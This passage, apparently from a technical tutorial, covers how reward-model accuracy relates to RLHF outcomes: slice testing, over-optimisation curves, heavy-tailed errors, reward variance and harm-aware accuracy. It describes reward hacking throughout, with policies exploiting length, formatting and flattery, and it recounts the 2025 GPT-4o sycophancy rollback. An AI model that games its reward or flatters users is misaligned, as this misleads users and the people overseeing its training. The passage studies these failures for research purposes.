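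A fixed list will miss problems that nobody thought of, so the team should also search the errors. It can group the 250 missed comparisons by topic or wording, or ask a language model to describe what they have in common, and then look for groups with an unusually high error rate. Such a search will always find some group that looks weak, even if only by chance. If a reward model has a true accuracy of 75% everywhere and the team examines 20 slices of 100 comparisons each, the worst slice will score about 67% on average. The team therefore has to measure any slice it finds again, on comparisons not used in the search, before treating it as a real weakness.

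*Patterning in Practice* traced a weak slice to its cause. Re-weighting the training comparisons had made accuracy collapse on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Because each comparison had its own weight, the researchers could identify a small class of comparisons that largely accounted for the collapse. They confirmed this with an ablation, a repeat experiment that isolates the suspected cause. They then replaced their three target slices with fifteen, one for each combination of difficulty and five domains. Average accuracy on RM-Bench rose to 68.6%, and accuracy on hard cases was still ten points above the original. But the slices that guided the re-weighting came from RM-Bench, and on RewardBench 2, which was not used to guide it, accuracy fell from 77.4% to 73.1%.

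### Sample size and many slices

When accuracy is near 50%, a margin of error of ±5 points takes about 385 comparisons. To get that many from a slice that makes up 20% of the data, the team needs a random sample of about 1,900 comparisons, or about 19,000 if the slice makes up 2%. Searching for more examples of a rare slice takes much less work. RM-Bench's hard chat score uses 387 comparisons, but they come from only 129 prompts, so its margin of error near 50% is between ±5 and ±9 points, depending on how often the reward model gets a prompt's three comparisons all right or all wrong.

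The usual confidence interval formula fails for very small slices. If a reward model is right on all 10 comparisons in a slice, the formula gives 100% with no margin of error. The Wilson interval, which Ma and colleagues use, includes every true accuracy at which the observed result would be unsurprising. For 10 out of 10, it runs from 72% to 100%.

Testing many slices also raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent slices and a 5% risk on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of slices. This widens the interval for the audit's small slice from about ±7 points to about ±10, or 29% to 49%, which is still below chance. If the team only wants a list of slices to investigate, it can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms on the list and misses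 fewer real problems than Bonferroni.

Slices also overlap. If most of the comparisons with a shorter preferred answer are also close ones, their low accuracy may be due more to closeness than to length. Splitting the audit data by five yes-or-no traits at once would leave only about 31 comparisons per cell. A regression that uses all five traits to predict whether the reward model is right makes better use of the data.

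### The worst slice and the average

Average accuracy can rise while accuracy on an important slice falls. Su and colleagues trained an AI judge on maths comparisons, and its accuracy on maths rose from 86.6% to 96.4%. Code improved too, but safety fell from 71.9% to 68.9%. The average of the three rose by almost four points. A report should therefore give accuracy on the worst of the planned slices beside the average, with that slice's confidence interval and size.

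A report of accuracy on a slice should also give the annotators' agreement on that slice, because the highest achievable accuracy differs between slices. Wang and colleagues report that in MultiPref, all annotators gave the same label on harmlessness in 87% of comparisons, while annotators took opposite sides on overall preference in 46%. An accuracy of 70% would be poor for harmlessness and possibly quite good for overall preference.

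The average itself depends on the mix of slices. Suppose the audit's team has a second reward model that is right on 80% of comparisons where the longer answer is preferred and 55% where the shorter one is. If accuracy within each slice stays the same, only the mix changes the totals:

| Comparisons where the shorter answer is preferred | First reward model (84% and 39%) | Second reward model (80% and 55%) |
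|---|---|---|
| 20% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 40% | 66.0% | 70.0% |
| 50% | 61.5% | 67.5% |
| 80% | 48.0% | 60.0% |

The two models tie on the audit's data. *Patterning in Practice* cites open preference datasets in which annotators chose the longer answer only 56% to 63% of the time. That is close to the table's second row, where the second model leads by four points. The team should weight the slices to match the answers it expects the reward model to score during training. That mix will change. If the policy learns to pad its answers, more of its longer answers will be longer without being better, and its comparisons will look more like those in the table's lower rows.

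## How can a policy exploit a reward model that scores well?

Suppose 1% of a policy's answers contain a flaw, such as a fabricated quotation, and the reward model scores every flawed answer above every sound one. In a test on random pairs of the policy's answers, only about 2% of the pairs include a flawed answer, so the flaw lowers accuracy by at most about two percentage points. In the invented audit, the flaw would account for at most about 20 of the 250 misses.

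Best-of-n sampling is much more sensitive to the flaw, because it returns a flawed answer whenever at least one of the n answers has it. The chance of that is 1 − 0.99ⁿ:

| Answers sampled (n) | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the winner is flawed | 1% | 4% | 15% | 47% | 92% |

A flaw that appears in one answer per thousand would lower the reward model's accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, far too little to detect in a test with 1,000 comparisons. Best-of-256 sampling would still return an answer with that flaw 23% of the time.

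Policy-gradient training pushes in the same direction. The policy that maximises the reward-model score minus λ times the KL divergence gives each answer its initial probability multiplied by exp(score / λ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose that λ = 0.05, all sound answers score the same, and flawed answers score only 0.3 higher. The odds of a flawed answer then rise by a factor of exp(6), or about 400. If 1% of answers were flawed initially, about 80% are flawed at the optimum. Training usually stops well before it reaches this optimum, but every update moves the policy toward it.

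### How much of a higher score is real?

Few reward models have such a clean-cut error. At the other extreme, suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus a random error, where quality and error are independent and both follow bell curves. If ρ is the correlation between score and quality, the accuracy on random pairs of answers is:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π

An accuracy of 75% therefore means a correlation of about 0.71. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show what happens under these assumptions when someone selects answers for their high scores. Expected quality rises by only a fraction of the rise in score:

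real share of the gain = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

This fraction equals ρ², which is one half at 75% accuracy. If best-of-n picks an answer that scores 3 points above the policy's average, its expected quality is only 1.5 points above average. The other 1.5 points are error, because a very high score is probably due to both good quality and an error that raised the score.

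| Accuracy | Correlation of score and quality | Real share of the gain in score | Gain in quality from best-of-64, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 10% | 0.7 |
| 65% | 0.45 | 21% | 1.1 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 50% | 1.7 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 90% | 2.2 |

"Accuracy" here means accuracy against true quality, whereas the audit's 75% is accuracy against one annotator's labels. If the reward model picks the majority's favourite 87% of the time, as in the earlier correction for label error, the real share is about 84%. That figure is rough because the correction assumed every comparison was equally contested, which can't be true if quality follows a bell curve.

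Under these assumptions, increasing n never lowers expected quality. Even at 60% accuracy, it improves answers on average, though with diminishing returns. A reward model with the 1% flaw could have the same accuracy but select worse answers as n grows. Accuracy can't distinguish the two models because it counts all errors equally, whether or not they are among the highest scores.

### When errors have heavy tails

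Very large errors are extremely rare when errors follow a bell curve. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows, so a few huge values can dominate an average. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines training with a KL penalty and proves that if the reward model's error is heavy-tailed, some policies can achieve arbitrarily high average scores with KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, even though the true quality of their answers is no better than the initial policy's. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

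These policies behave like the initial policy nearly all the time and very occasionally give an answer with an enormous error. If answers of some kind had probability q at the start and the policy now gives them with a small probability α, the KL divergence is about α × log(α/q). To raise its average score by 1, a policy can produce an error of 100 once in a hundred answers or an error of a million once in a million. The KL cost depends on how rare such errors were to begin with:

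| Size of the rare error | How often the policy produces it | KL cost if errors above x have probability 1/x² | KL cost if they have probability exp(−x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.046 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0009 | 1.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 1.00 |

With the heavy tail in the third column, the KL divergence needed for the same gain in score falls almost to zero, so no KL penalty can prevent that gain. With the light tail in the last column, the divergence needed stays near 1. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the quality of the best policy under the penalty grows without bound as the penalty weakens.

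The same contrast holds when answers are selected by a score threshold, which resembles best-of-n with a very large n. As the threshold rises, the expected quality of the selected answers falls back to the policy's average if the error is heavy-tailed, but can keep rising if the error is light-tailed.

To see which case is realistic, they examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed, and so did the smaller model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. A search for inputs with extreme scores found nothing that a policy could exploit with a small KL divergence. The highest-scoring input was less than two points above the average, and the Llama model was so unlikely to write it that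 using it in 1% of answers would require a KL divergence of about 13.

These are two reward models from several years ago, and the distribution of scores is only indirect evidence about the distribution of errors. Kwa and colleagues also point out that the catastrophic policies are one family among many with high scores, and that training may well not find them. A more practical concern is that the reassuring result assumes independence, which they think real reward models violate. The flaw at the start of this section has no heavy tail, since every flawed answer could get the same modest bonus, but selection still fails because the answers that get the bonus are bad.

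### When the policy's answers change

A reward model learns from a fixed set of comparisons, but training a policy on its scores changes the answers it has to score. This change in inputs between training and use is called distribution shift. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy that earns reward for length can keep adding words until its answers are longer than any in the comparisons, which provide no evidence that longer is still better at that length.

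Low average error on the original data offers little protection against exploitation, because the reward model can still be very wrong about rare answers. Suppose its average error on the training distribution is 0.01, on a scale where answers typically differ by about 1. A kind of answer that makes up 0.1% of that distribution could then have an error of 10 without raising the average above 0.01. If training makes those answers common, the average error under the new policy can be as much as a thousand times larger.

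*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) measures harm by regret, the gap in true reward between the trained policy and the best possible one. It proves that, for a given data distribution, a low enough expected error guarantees low regret. But it also proves that for any fixed level of error, however small, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model meets that level and the resulting policy still has high regret. Similar problems remain when training penalizes moving away from the initial policy.

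If the test answers came from other language models, a reward model's test accuracy can be far from its accuracy on the policy's own answers, even before training has changed the policy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trained a reward model on comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with answers from many models. It was right on 76.2% of UltraFeedback pairs but on only 58.7% of pairs written by the policy they were about to train. Another reward model, trained only on that policy's answers, was right on 63.0% of UltraFeedback pairs and 66.0% of the policy's pairs. A leaderboard that used UltraFeedback's answers would score the first model 13 points higher, although it was seven points worse on the answers it would have to score in training. The labels in both tests came from a single reference reward, so disagreement among annotators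 can't explain the difference.

### How true quality rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation systematically in 2022. Human labels for so many experiments would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the reference reward. They used its scores to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the smaller models, using best-of-n and PPO, and tracked the reference reward as optimisation progressed.

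The reference reward first rose and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept climbing. Two formulas fitted the curves well. In both, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and R is the gain in reference reward:

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

PPO: R = d × (α − β × log d)

The coefficient α describes how fast the reference reward improves at first, and β describes how fast the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. Both are fitted to the data and depend on the reward model's size and training set. The PPO formula cannot be right very close to the start, because it implies an infinite slope there.

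For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n. With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the formula gives:

| n | d | Gain in reference reward |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, best-of-16 achieves 90% of the maximum gain with about a ninth of the samples. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 before running the experiment with n = 60,000, so its good fit there counts as a prediction.

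Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so the reference reward peaked higher. Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. The researchers found weak evidence for their suspicion that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would hold up equally well under optimisation, regardless of size. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion because it was better to begin with, but its reference reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

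PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same reference reward, so a KL limit that is safe for one method doesn't show what limit is safe for the other. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the reference reward against the smaller model's score. Adding a KL penalty to PPO had the same effect on the reference reward as stopping earlier, although they warn that this finding may depend heavily on the training settings.

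Independent Gaussian noise can't explain these curves, because it never makes quality fall as the score rises. Gao and colleagues connect such noise with α, since it makes the reference reward grow more slowly than the score from the start. They attribute most of the later decline, and therefore β, to distribution shift. If that is right, collecting fresh comparisons during training should reduce the decline but not the noise. Under simplifying assumptions, they predict that splitting a PPO run into k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, adds β × d × log k to the final reference reward, but they did not test this.

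Gao and colleagues treat the reference reward as correct by definition, so their experiments can't show what happens when annotators prefer a confident false answer to a hesitant true one. The reference and the smaller reward models also belong to the same family and may share blind spots that human annotators would not have. The policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, so Gao and colleagues advise caution in extrapolating to stronger policies.

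Later experiments found the same general pattern but make KL divergence look even less useful as a measure of risk, because how far a policy can safely move evidently depends on how well the reward model stays accurate as the policy changes. Razin and colleagues used other models and another reference reward, and also found that the true reward levels off and may decline if training against an imperfect reward model goes on long enough. In their runs, policies reached a given reference reward with less KL divergence when the reward model was more accurate. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), the reward model keeps learning during training and takes the policy's internal activations as an extra input. Policies trained this way moved further from their starting point than those trained with a frozen reward model, and an AI judge still preferred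 their answers more often.

### An accurate reward model can teach slowly

Even without exploitation, a reward model with high accuracy can disappoint if its scores are too close together. In the earlier example, four answers scored 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and RLOO put the first answer 0.37 above its baseline. If another reward model scored them 0.507, 0.503, 0.505 and 0.502, the order and accuracy would be the same, but the first answer would be only 0.0037 above its baseline. The push toward it would be a hundred times weaker.

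Razin and colleagues define reward variance as the variance of the reward model's scores across a given policy's answers to a given prompt. They prove that the training time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The bound applies to improvement in true quality as well as in the score, however accurate the reward model is.

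A developer could undo the shrinkage in the example by multiplying all scores by 100. Razin and colleagues therefore put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. On that scale, low variance means that the reward model separates answers in general but barely separates the ones this policy tends to write. The same reward model can have high variance for one policy and low variance for another.

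Their main experiment used ArmoRM, an open reward model, as the reference reward and Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, as the policy. They trained five reward models and varied the share of prompts whose comparisons came from the policy, while the remaining prompts kept their UltraFeedback answers. They built another reward model by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, so it was perfectly accurate but had little variance.

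| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

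They then trained the policy with RLOO for six epochs (passes over the prompts), three times for each reward model. The perfectly accurate model with compressed scores raised the reference reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on an imperfect reward model beat training on ArmoRM itself, even though ArmoRM was also used to judge the result. Across the seven reward models, the correlation between variance and the increase in reference reward after one epoch was 0.83.

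We can't tell from the five ordinary reward models whether variance was the cause, because their variance and their accuracy on the policy's answers rise together. The evidence that variance has a separate effect comes from the two perfectly accurate models, one of which is artificial. The imperfect models' advantage was in speed, and with longer training the reference reward stopped rising sooner under them and sometimes fell.

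High variance alone is not enough either. In another experiment with public reward models and several policies, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and training against it raised its own score the most. But it was only 65.4% accurate on RewardBench, and the reference reward did not rise correspondingly. No single reward model was best for all the policies.

All this applies to policy-gradient training. Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it, even if its scores are close together.

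The variance in reward scores can also shrink during training. Huang and colleagues observed that the answers to a prompt grow more alike in the later stages, and that the reward model then often gives them nearly identical scores. If the remaining differences in score are mostly noise, GRPO may reinforce some answers at random. Huang and colleagues added a term to the reward model's training objective that spreads out the scores of answers to the same prompt. Without it, the policy's win rate was about two points lower.

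### Which errors matter during training?

Accuracy treats every wrongly ranked pair as equally bad. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, argue that the effect of an error depends on how likely the policy is to write the answer and on what the policy would otherwise have learned. In the simplest version of their theory, each answer has its own adjustable parameter, and the push on an answer is:

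push = probability of the answer × (its score − the policy's average score)

Suppose the best answer to a prompt has a true quality of 1 and an initial probability of 1%. A mediocre answer has a quality of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and all other answers have a quality of −1. If the scores equal true quality, the average score is −0.62. The push on each answer is its probability times the gap between its score and the average, which is about 0.016 (0.01 × 1.62) for the best answer and 0.28 (0.20 × 1.42) for the mediocre one. The mediocre answer's probability therefore rises much faster, which raises the average. Once the mediocre answer dominates, the best answer scores only 0.2 above the average and has become very unlikely, so training almost stops.

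Suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1. The average reward drops to −0.98, and only the best answer scores above it, so the policy moves straight toward the best answer. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved by this error can be arbitrarily large if the best answer is unlikely enough at the start. In their simulations, which use the same three quality levels, the policy stays on the mediocre answer for a while when the reward is accurate but bypasses it when the reward model makes this error.

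They sort errors by effect:

| Error | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A bad answer scores above the best one | none | harmful: the policy may learn to prefer the bad answer |
| A bad answer gets a middling score | the score is above the policy's initial average, and the bad answer starts out more likely than the best one | harmful: training may stall near the bad answer |
| An answer gets a wrong score below the policy's initial average | it is not actually the best answer | usually benign: the answer doesn't gain probability |
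| An answer gets any wrong score | the policy is very unlikely to write it at the start | benign: training barely changes |
| A mediocre answer gets a low score | it starts out more likely than the best one | can be beneficial: the policy avoids getting stuck |

Under the theorem, an error on an unlikely answer counts as benign only if the answer's initial probability is below a limit, and that limit shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. The theorem therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the example of the 1% flaw. It also doesn't cover best-of-n, which can find a rare answer by drawing more samples.

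The theory also covers only a single prompt and a policy much simpler than a neural network, with updates calculated exactly rather than estimated from sampled answers. The result on beneficial errors also assumes that changing the probability of one answer doesn't directly affect the scores the policy uses to rank the others. In a real language model, answers share parameters, and a habit such as flattery can earn a little extra reward on thousands of prompts. Each flattering answer may be rare, but training strengthens what they have in common. An error that looks benign on one prompt could therefore be harmful when it recurs on many.

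Shang and colleagues found the predicted stalling in a real language model, though they used a program as the judge instead of a reward model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to follow two formatting instructions at once. In one version, each instruction was worth half a point. In the other, the policy got one point for following both and nothing otherwise. When one instruction was much easier at the start, half points could lead the policy to learn only the easy one, while all-or-nothing scoring could get it to learn both. When the two were about equally easy, both schemes tended to work. In some cases, though, half points worked and all-or-nothing scoring failed, so the starting probabilities of following each instruction don't alone determine the outcome.

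A team can't easily classify its own reward model's errors this way, since it would need to know the true quality of each answer. But part of the classification needs less information. If the rejected answer in a misranked pair scores below the policy's average, the error is probably harmless. Shang and colleagues use this to adjust accuracy, and the next section covers their results.

### What policies have actually exploited

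*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) uses a preference model as the main reward for open-ended tasks because a program can't verify the responses. Huang and colleagues list length, Markdown formatting, emojis and certain short phrases among the patterns that policies exploit in these rewards.

Writing overly long answers is the oldest of these exploits. Gao and colleagues mention that, in other experiments with the InstructGPT setup, optimised policies wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones.

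The problem persists with much better reward models. Huang and colleagues used Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which scores 84.1 on RewardBench 2, as the frozen reward model in their baseline runs. They compared the policies before and after training with AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares each answer with one from a fixed reference model. One version of its win rate corrects for length. They also used ratings on MT-Bench:

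| Policy | Average length | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length | MT-Bench rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 2,218 | 15.8% | 15.5% | 6.4 |
| after RLOO | 3,174 | 26.0% | 21.9% | 6.4 |
| after GRPO | 3,012 | 25.6% | 22.7% | 6.3 |
| LLaMA3-8B before training | 1,899 | 22.6% | 22.9% | 6.9 |
| after RLOO | 2,186 | 30.2% | 28.4% | 7.1 |
| after GRPO | 2,216 | 32.6% | 29.5% | 7.0 |

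RLOO made the smaller policy's answers 43% longer. That policy's win rate rose by about ten points, but by only six after the correction for length, and its MT-Bench rating didn't change. The larger policy's answers grew by 15%, and it kept more of its gain after the correction. Both policies probably improved, but both also earned some reward for length, even though the reward model had a high benchmark score.

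The best-known case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published in May 2025, explains that the update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this signal had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

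The standard offline evaluations had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation among its release tests and went ahead with the release. The A/B test was a poor safeguard against sycophancy because users tend to like flattery in the moment. It measured that immediate reaction, which is close to what the thumbs-up signal had rewarded.

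## How well does accuracy predict the policy that results?

The team in the invented audit has a reward model with 75% accuracy and a new one, from an earlier example, with 77%. The extra two points are useful only if they lead to a better policy. The team can test this directly by training a policy against each reward model. Several research groups have done this with many reward models and found correlations between reward-model accuracy and policy quality ranging from 0.87 to below zero.

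Four experiments cover most of that range. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) describes ten reward models made by reversing different shares of the training labels. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), which introduced PPE, reports public votes on the finished policies. Malik and colleagues checked whether RewardBench 2 scores predict results outside the benchmark, and Shang and colleagues tested a version of accuracy that doesn't penalize errors they expect to be harmless.

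| Study | Reward models | Initial policy | Method | Standard of quality | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10, with some labels reversed | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | best-of-n | another of the ten reward models | 0.75 (ranks) |
| | | | PPO | the same | 0.61 (ranks) |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 public ones | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DPO | 12,190 human votes | 0.77 |
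| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | best-of-16 | seven public tests | 0.87 |
| | 17 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | PPO | nine public tests | a plateau |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 public ones | four, with 1 to 3 billion parameters | RLOO | score from ArmoRM | −0.21 to 0.34 (ranks) |

### Picking the best of several answers

Accuracy predicts best-of-n results fairly well. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, each of the ten reward models took a turn as the reference reward while the other nine stood in for it, which gave 90 pairings. For each pairing, they measured how often the two models ranked RewardBench's answers the same way. They also measured how much of the possible improvement the policy achieved:

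share of the gain = (reference reward with the reward model − initial reference reward) / (reference reward with the reference itself − initial reference reward)

If optimising directly for the reference would raise its score from 1 to 3, and optimising for the reward model raises it to 2.2, the share of the possible gain achieved is 0.6. The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n.

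A team that has to pick one reward model cares most about the top of the ranking. Wen and colleagues took the most accurate of the nine reward models, noted where its policy ranked, and averaged one divided by that rank. The average would be 1 if that model always gave the best policy, and about 0.31 if the choice were random. It was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO. A choice that always came second would average 0.5.

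Reward models with similar accuracy behaved differently. Heavier best-of-n selection hardly ever lowered the reference reward when the reference was the model trained on unaltered labels, but it lowered the reference reward noticeably for nearly all the other models when the reference was trained on data with 15% of the labels reversed. The bell-curve calculation from the previous section, which uses accuracy to estimate how much of a gain in score is real, would not have predicted this difference.

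Malik and colleagues used a much larger and more varied set of 113 reward models. Tulu 3 8B SFT, which had not yet been trained on preferences, generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven public tests of maths, code, general knowledge and other skills. Each reward model selected one answer per prompt, and the researchers graded the selected answers as if they were the policy's only ones. The average grade correlated with the RewardBench 2 score at 0.87. If the 113 reward models were independent, the 95% interval would be about 0.82 to 0.91, but many are variants of one another, so the real uncertainty is larger.

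Among the benchmark's domains, factuality had the highest correlation with the average grade. The maths domain predicted results in maths and code especially well. Focus and Ties were less predictive, but none of the seven tests measured the skills those two domains cover.

### Training a policy

The relationship weakens when training changes the policy itself. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the rank correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.61 with PPO, which they ran without a KL penalty. Both methods used the same reward models and starting policy, so this is one of the cleaner comparisons between them.

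In Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, reward-model accuracy mattered only up to a point. The initial policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a DPO policy trained on the same preference data as the reward models averaged 60.3. Poor reward models produced poor policies, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 all brought the policy to roughly the DPO policy's level, so raising a score from 55 to 65 would have helped little. Malik and colleagues reported the best intermediate version of each policy, which may have hidden some differences between reward models, because a policy that got worse late in training would still be reported at its best.

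Some reward models with high benchmark scores produced policies far below the plateau. PPO results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy were built from different models, even closely related ones. Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct are both further-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, but reward models built on the Instruct version often did not improve the Tulu policy. Results also dropped when the reward model was trained on one collection of prompts and PPO used another. Malik and colleagues repeated the runs with a weaker KL penalty, and the gap remained. They therefore advise teams to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model and prompts instead of downloading the reward model itself.

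Frick and colleagues used human votes, the most direct standard of quality. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, nine reward models each chose the best answer and paired it with another of random rank, which produced nine sets of comparisons. The researchers used DPO to train one policy on each set, then put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, where users compared answers without knowing which model wrote them. The reward models were popular ones with high RewardBench scores, so they were hard to tell apart.

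The best policy scored 1216 on Chatbot Arena's scale and the worst 1172, so users would prefer the best to the worst about 56% of the time. The initial policy scored 1178, and four of the nine trained policies scored slightly lower, though well within the margin of error. Nemotron-4-340B, by far the largest reward model, produced the lowest-scoring policy. Rankings on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes.

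Accuracy on PPE's human-preference comparisons was the best single predictor, with a correlation of 0.77. PPE also has each reward model rank 20 well-known chatbots, but how well this ranking matched the public's predicted almost nothing about the trained policies. Accuracy on questions with verifiable answers was less predictive. In the published scores, its average has a correlation of about 0.60 with the votes. This falls to about 0.33 without the best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, so the result depends heavily on one reward model.

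### Averages and weakest categories

A reward model's score in its weakest category of prompts might predict the resulting policy better than its average score does. Frick and colleagues tested this with six categories of human-preference prompts, including hard prompts, code and maths. They standardised the scores in each category to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then summarised each reward model by a low quantile of its six scores instead of the average. The lowest quantile is the score in the model's weakest category.

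Suppose one reward model scores 1.0, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and −1.3 across six categories, while another scores 0.2 in all of them. The first has the higher average, 0.27, but the second is safer if the policy exploits the category where the first scores −1.3.

Summarizing accuracy with a low quantile raised its correlation with the votes from 0.77 to 0.80. That difference means little with nine reward models, since the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.80 runs from about 0.3 to 0.96. The 0.80 was also the best result from many summaries that the researchers tried, and the 0.77 was the highest of 49 correlations (seven measures for each of seven groups of prompts). If 49 independent measures had no relation to the votes, at least one would still reach 0.77 about 30% of the time. The actual measures overlap heavily, which lowers that chance, and luck is also a less likely explanation because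 accuracy was an obvious candidate before anyone saw the votes.

Nearly every measure predicted the votes better at lower quantiles, which is the better evidence for looking at weak categories. But all the measures were evaluated on the same nine policies, so the idea is worth testing on new reward models before preferring one quantile over another.

### Forgiving the harmless errors

Shang and colleagues turned part of their theory from the previous section, that errors on answers scoring below the policy's average are usually harmless, into a measure called harm-aware accuracy. It is the share of test prompts for which:

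highest score of a rejected answer < the larger of (score of the preferred answer, policy's average score)

The reward model being tested produces all of these scores. If a prompt has several rejected answers, the formula uses the highest-scoring one. The policy's average score is the mean score of ten answers that the initial policy writes to the same prompt. Ordinary accuracy uses the same formula without that average.

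Suppose the reward model scores the preferred answer 1.0 and the rejected answer 1.4. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error. If the policy's own answers average 2.0, harm-aware accuracy does not count it, because both answers score below what the policy already writes. If the policy's answers average 1.2, harm-aware accuracy does count it, because training could push the policy toward the rejected answer. Harm-aware accuracy can therefore never be lower than ordinary accuracy, and it can differ between policies for the same reward model.

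The measure can make a reward model look better than it is if the model overrates everything the policy writes. Such a model will have a high policy average, so many of its errors on the test answers won't count against it, even if it can't tell the policy's good answers from the bad ones.

To test the measure, Shang and colleagues trained four policies with RLOO against each of 13 reward models, three times per combination, on prompts from UltraFeedback. ArmoRM served as the reference reward, both for labelling the test comparisons and for judging the policies. Their published results give these rank correlations with the increase in reference reward:

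| Policy | Accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | −0.24 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.18 | −0.89 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

Harm-aware accuracy clearly helped for the two Llama policies but barely helped for the others. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the two measures are nearly identical. This policy had no chat training, so its own answers probably scored lower than most of the rejected answers, which would leave few errors to discount. Another variant, which gave less weight to answers the policy was unlikely to write, did not help consistently.

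Choosing the reward model with the highest ordinary accuracy would have lost 26%, 18%, 16% and 3% of the best available gain for the four policies, in the table's order. Choosing by harm-aware accuracy would have lost none of that gain for either Llama policy, 22% for OLMo and 3% for Qwen.

The results for one small reward model, internlm2-1_8b-reward, show how much the outcome can depend on the policy. Its accuracy was 82.8%, in the upper half of the 13 reward models. Training Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct against it lowered the reference reward by 1.95, while training against each of the other reward models raised it by 0.35 to 0.46. It was also the worst choice for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen, but the best for OLMo. Its low RewardBench 2 score, 39.0, would have been a warning, but RM-Gemma-2B scores even lower, at 30.6, and was among the three best for every policy except Qwen.

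### More accurate judges that train worse policies

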